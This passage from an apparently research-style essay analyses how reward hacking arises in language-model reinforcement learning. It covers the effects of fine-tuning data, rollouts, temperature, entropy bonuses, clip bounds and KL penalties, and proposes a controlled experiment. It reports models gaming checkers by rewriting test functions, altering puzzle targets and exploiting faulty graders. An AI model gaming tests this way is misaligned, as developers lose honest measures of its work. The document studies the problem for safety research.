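The rates for the rarest words are also uncertain because they correspond to only one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so "Tuesday" and "ocean" may have been closer at the start than the table suggests. The words also differ in how easily they fit into a story about a forest. The model shifted towards a different kind of story to include "Tuesday", but it could include "copper" just by mentioning a copper key or copper-coloured leaves.

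Fine-tuning data can change the starting rate of hacking far more than temperature does. In *Countdown-Code*, the model receives a number puzzle and the program that checks it, and can edit both. When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on every solution from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the checker, 15,599 in all. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks.

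After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but most of them started within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The hacking rate peaked at 80 to 90% in two of the larger models and stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B.

Fine-tuning on any solutions might have had this effect, so the researchers also removed the hacks from the data and repeated the training for one model. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. In another test, they kept the dataset at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking started latest with 5% in all three models. One model reached about 80% hacking at every percentage, so for that model the share of hacks in the data mainly affected when hacking started.

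Prior exposure can also change which exploit the model uses. A 7-billion-parameter model previously exposed to o4-mini's hacks rewrote the test function, as o4-mini sometimes had. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only with reinforcement learning changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured how quickly a model returns to hacking after it has stopped. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems with the same three exploits that Golechha and colleagues used. Hacking rose above 25% after 164 steps and stayed there until they switched to a reliable checker. Over 80 steps with that checker, hacking fell from 40% to 3%. After they restored the faulty checker, hacking passed 25% again in 22 steps.

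Both runs used the same settings, so most of the original 164 steps must reflect where the model started. The step at which hacking begins is therefore little guide to a recipe's effect unless the models compared have had similar earlier training.

### Honest solutions compete with the exploit

Exploration could also delay hacking. A model that explores more may find honest solutions to problems it could not solve before, and these reduce the exploit's advantage.

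Prime Intellect found evidence of this competition. In a second experiment, it rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that also had to meet explicit requirements, such as using no commas. The reward for the word stayed the same while the researchers changed how the requirements were scored:

| Reward for the stated requirements | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| Nearly impossible to earn | 38 |
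| Already at its maximum, one easy requirement | 47 |
| Already at its maximum, any one of the requirements | 51 |
| Improving gradually, all requirements | 58 |
| Improving gradually, seven requirements | 77 |

The hack spread most slowly when the model could still improve at the real task. Prime Intellect describes this as competition for a limited learning signal. If the training divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, this normalisation explains the effect more precisely. When every response scores the same on the real task, only the hidden word makes rewards differ, and training reinforces it at full strength. If real-task scores have twice the standard deviation of the hidden reward and vary independently of it, the reinforcement of the word falls to 45% of that strength.

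The experiment may understate the competition between hacks and honest attempts in programming tasks, where a program that skips the tests usually replaces an honest attempt. In the experiment, a text can contain "silver" and still meet every requirement.

Some exploration settings help models find honest solutions to hard problems. In *TGRL* (2026), an entropy bonus raised a 14-billion-parameter model's scores on two sets of competition problems by 5.7 and 3.0 points, but lowered its scores on three other benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.4 points. In *Learning on the Job*, raising the upper clip bound, ε_high, improved test accuracy, and entropy rose as well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that this bound affects the level at which performance settles as well as how fast training gets there. Performance rose with the bound up to an optimal range and then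 fell.

These gains could protect a model from hacking if honest solutions become common first, but they may only postpone it. In the runs by Beigi and colleagues, the share of solutions that passed the full tests rose to 49% by about step 100, then fell to 12% as hacking became dominant. In *Countdown-Code*, hacking also began when honest performance levelled off or dropped. Improvement in honest performance can hold back an exploit, but it eventually stops, especially if some problems are too hard for the model.

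An exploit that already outnumbers honest solutions can displace them quickly. Moya and colleagues started GRPO from two fine-tuned models in which hacks made up 56% and 61% of accepted answers. After 320 sampled responses, those shares had risen to 98% and 99.5%, and correct answers had fallen from about 31% of all responses to 2.2% and 0.5%.

The effect of exploration should therefore depend on whether the exploit or honest solutions are ahead on a given prompt. A setting that makes all rewarded responses spread equally faster brings hacking forward on prompts where the exploit would have become dominant anyway. On prompts where honest solutions are ahead, they become dominant sooner, and the exploit may never account for half of the rollouts.

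Raising the sampling temperature reduces the lead of whichever is more common, honest solutions or the exploit. Suppose that at one position the token that starts an honest solution has a probability of 0.05 and the exploit token 0.001, a ratio of 50 to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1 reduces the ratio to about 26 to 1. A higher temperature therefore helps the exploit only while it is less common than honest solutions.

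It is therefore plausible that exploration delays hacking on moderately difficult problems by helping the model find honest solutions. The argument is weak for problems the model cannot solve at all, because exploration will not turn up an honest solution. Most problems were very hard in Golechha and colleagues' runs, where hacking was common.

### Weighing the evidence for each setting

The closest test of an entropy bonus used small grid puzzles. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move through text versions of these puzzles. In one puzzle, a boat is meant to complete laps and earns reward for crossing certain tiles, but it can collect the reward by moving back and forth over a single tile. The researchers tracked the reward the model received and a hidden score for the intended behaviour.

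Training raised the received reward without improving the hidden score, and tuning an entropy bonus did not change this. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models are competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy early and settle on it before discovering a safer one. In the running example, by contrast, the exploit is rare and most attempts are honest. The result is therefore evidence that an entropy bonus does little against an exploit that is already common, as the earlier calculations suggest, but it doesn't show whether the bonus helps a model find a rare exploit.

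*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* suggests that a high temperature can delay hacking rather than hasten it. How quickly its models collapsed into short answers depended on the temperature and the number of rollouts, and the researchers recommend a high temperature and a moderate number of rollouts. But their reward for confidence directly favours low entropy, so a high temperature works against the exploit itself. The finding may not apply to loopholes in a test suite, which have no such link to entropy.

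*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds a test of the KL penalty on the `run_tests()` loophole. Without regularisation, the model's hacking rate reached 49.8%. Increasing the penalty's weight suppressed hacking but also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. The penalty worked mostly by preventing learning of any kind, which agrees with the earlier calculations.

| Setting | Measured effect on hacking | Effect derived from the mechanism | Main weakness of the evidence |
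|---|---|---|---|
| More rollouts per prompt | earlier onset | push up to about twice as strong while the exploit is rare | each step also uses more rollouts |
| Higher learning rate | onset changes markedly, probably earlier | faster growth at each update | honest learning speeds up too |
| Higher upper clip bound | two of four models hacked after an increase | typically a quarter to a third fewer batches, but no effect with one update per batch | group size, prompt and earlier training also changed |
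| Entropy bonus | did not fix hacking in grid puzzles | earlier discovery, little restraint later | the exploit was the easy behaviour there |
| Higher temperature | slower collapse with a confidence reward | a rare exploit appears about twice as often at 1.2 | that reward itself favours low entropy |
| More updates per batch | none | fewer batches until the clip bound applies | no experiment counted hacks |
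| Weaker KL penalty | earlier hacking in one sweep | a few per cent earlier at the values developers use | few runs per value |

The evidence is strongest for the number of rollouts, because Deng and colleagues repeated each of those recipes ten times and changed only the number of rollouts between them. This counts as an exploration setting because developers sample more rollouts partly to find rare successes. The evidence for clip-higher is an arithmetic argument and one group's decision to raise it when they wanted hacking. That decision shows they expected the setting to encourage hacking, but not that it did.

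### An experiment that varies only the clip bound

No published study appears to have varied only ε_high while counting exploits, but researchers already sweep clip bounds for other purposes. Park and colleagues, for example, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three values of ε_high and five of ε_low. They measured entropy and accuracy on grade-school mathematics, with no planted loophole. The same kind of sweep in Deng and colleagues' LeetCode environment would directly test whether ε_high affects how soon hacking arrives.

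The simplest version of the experiment has four groups of runs, which combine an ε_high of 0.2 or 0.28 with one or four passes over each batch. The model, prompts, learning rate, group size, temperature and KL penalty would stay the same. With one pass over fresh rollouts, hacking should start at the same point under both clip bounds, which provides a check on the experiment. With four passes, the running example predicts that hacking will start after 14 batches under the higher bound and 21 under the lower, though the difference in a real run depends on the step size.

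Such an experiment needs many repetitions because onset varies widely between runs. Two sets of five runs with the same recipe differed in median onset by 23.5% on average, about as much as the expected effect. If the variation is similar, detecting a change of one quarter with 80% probability would take roughly 50 runs per group, and detecting a change of one third would take about 30. Deng and colleagues' smaller model took about 13 GPU-hours per run, so 200 runs would need some 2,700 GPU-hours, less than a third of what they used for their dataset. Making four passes per batch would increase this total.

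Recording both the first rewarded exploit and the onset of hacking would separate discovery from amplification. Some runs could start from a model fine-tuned to use the exploit in 1% of responses, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The exploit would appear almost immediately in those runs, so any difference between the clip bounds would come from amplification. The same design could test an entropy bonus or a higher temperature in place of the clip bound.

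The results should also include the model's honest success rate at the onset of hacking. If clip-higher simply speeds up all learning, hacking will start in fewer steps but at about the same honest success rate. If it favours the exploit, that rate will be lower. If exploration protects the model by helping it find honest solutions first, the rate will be higher, and hacking may start later or not at all.
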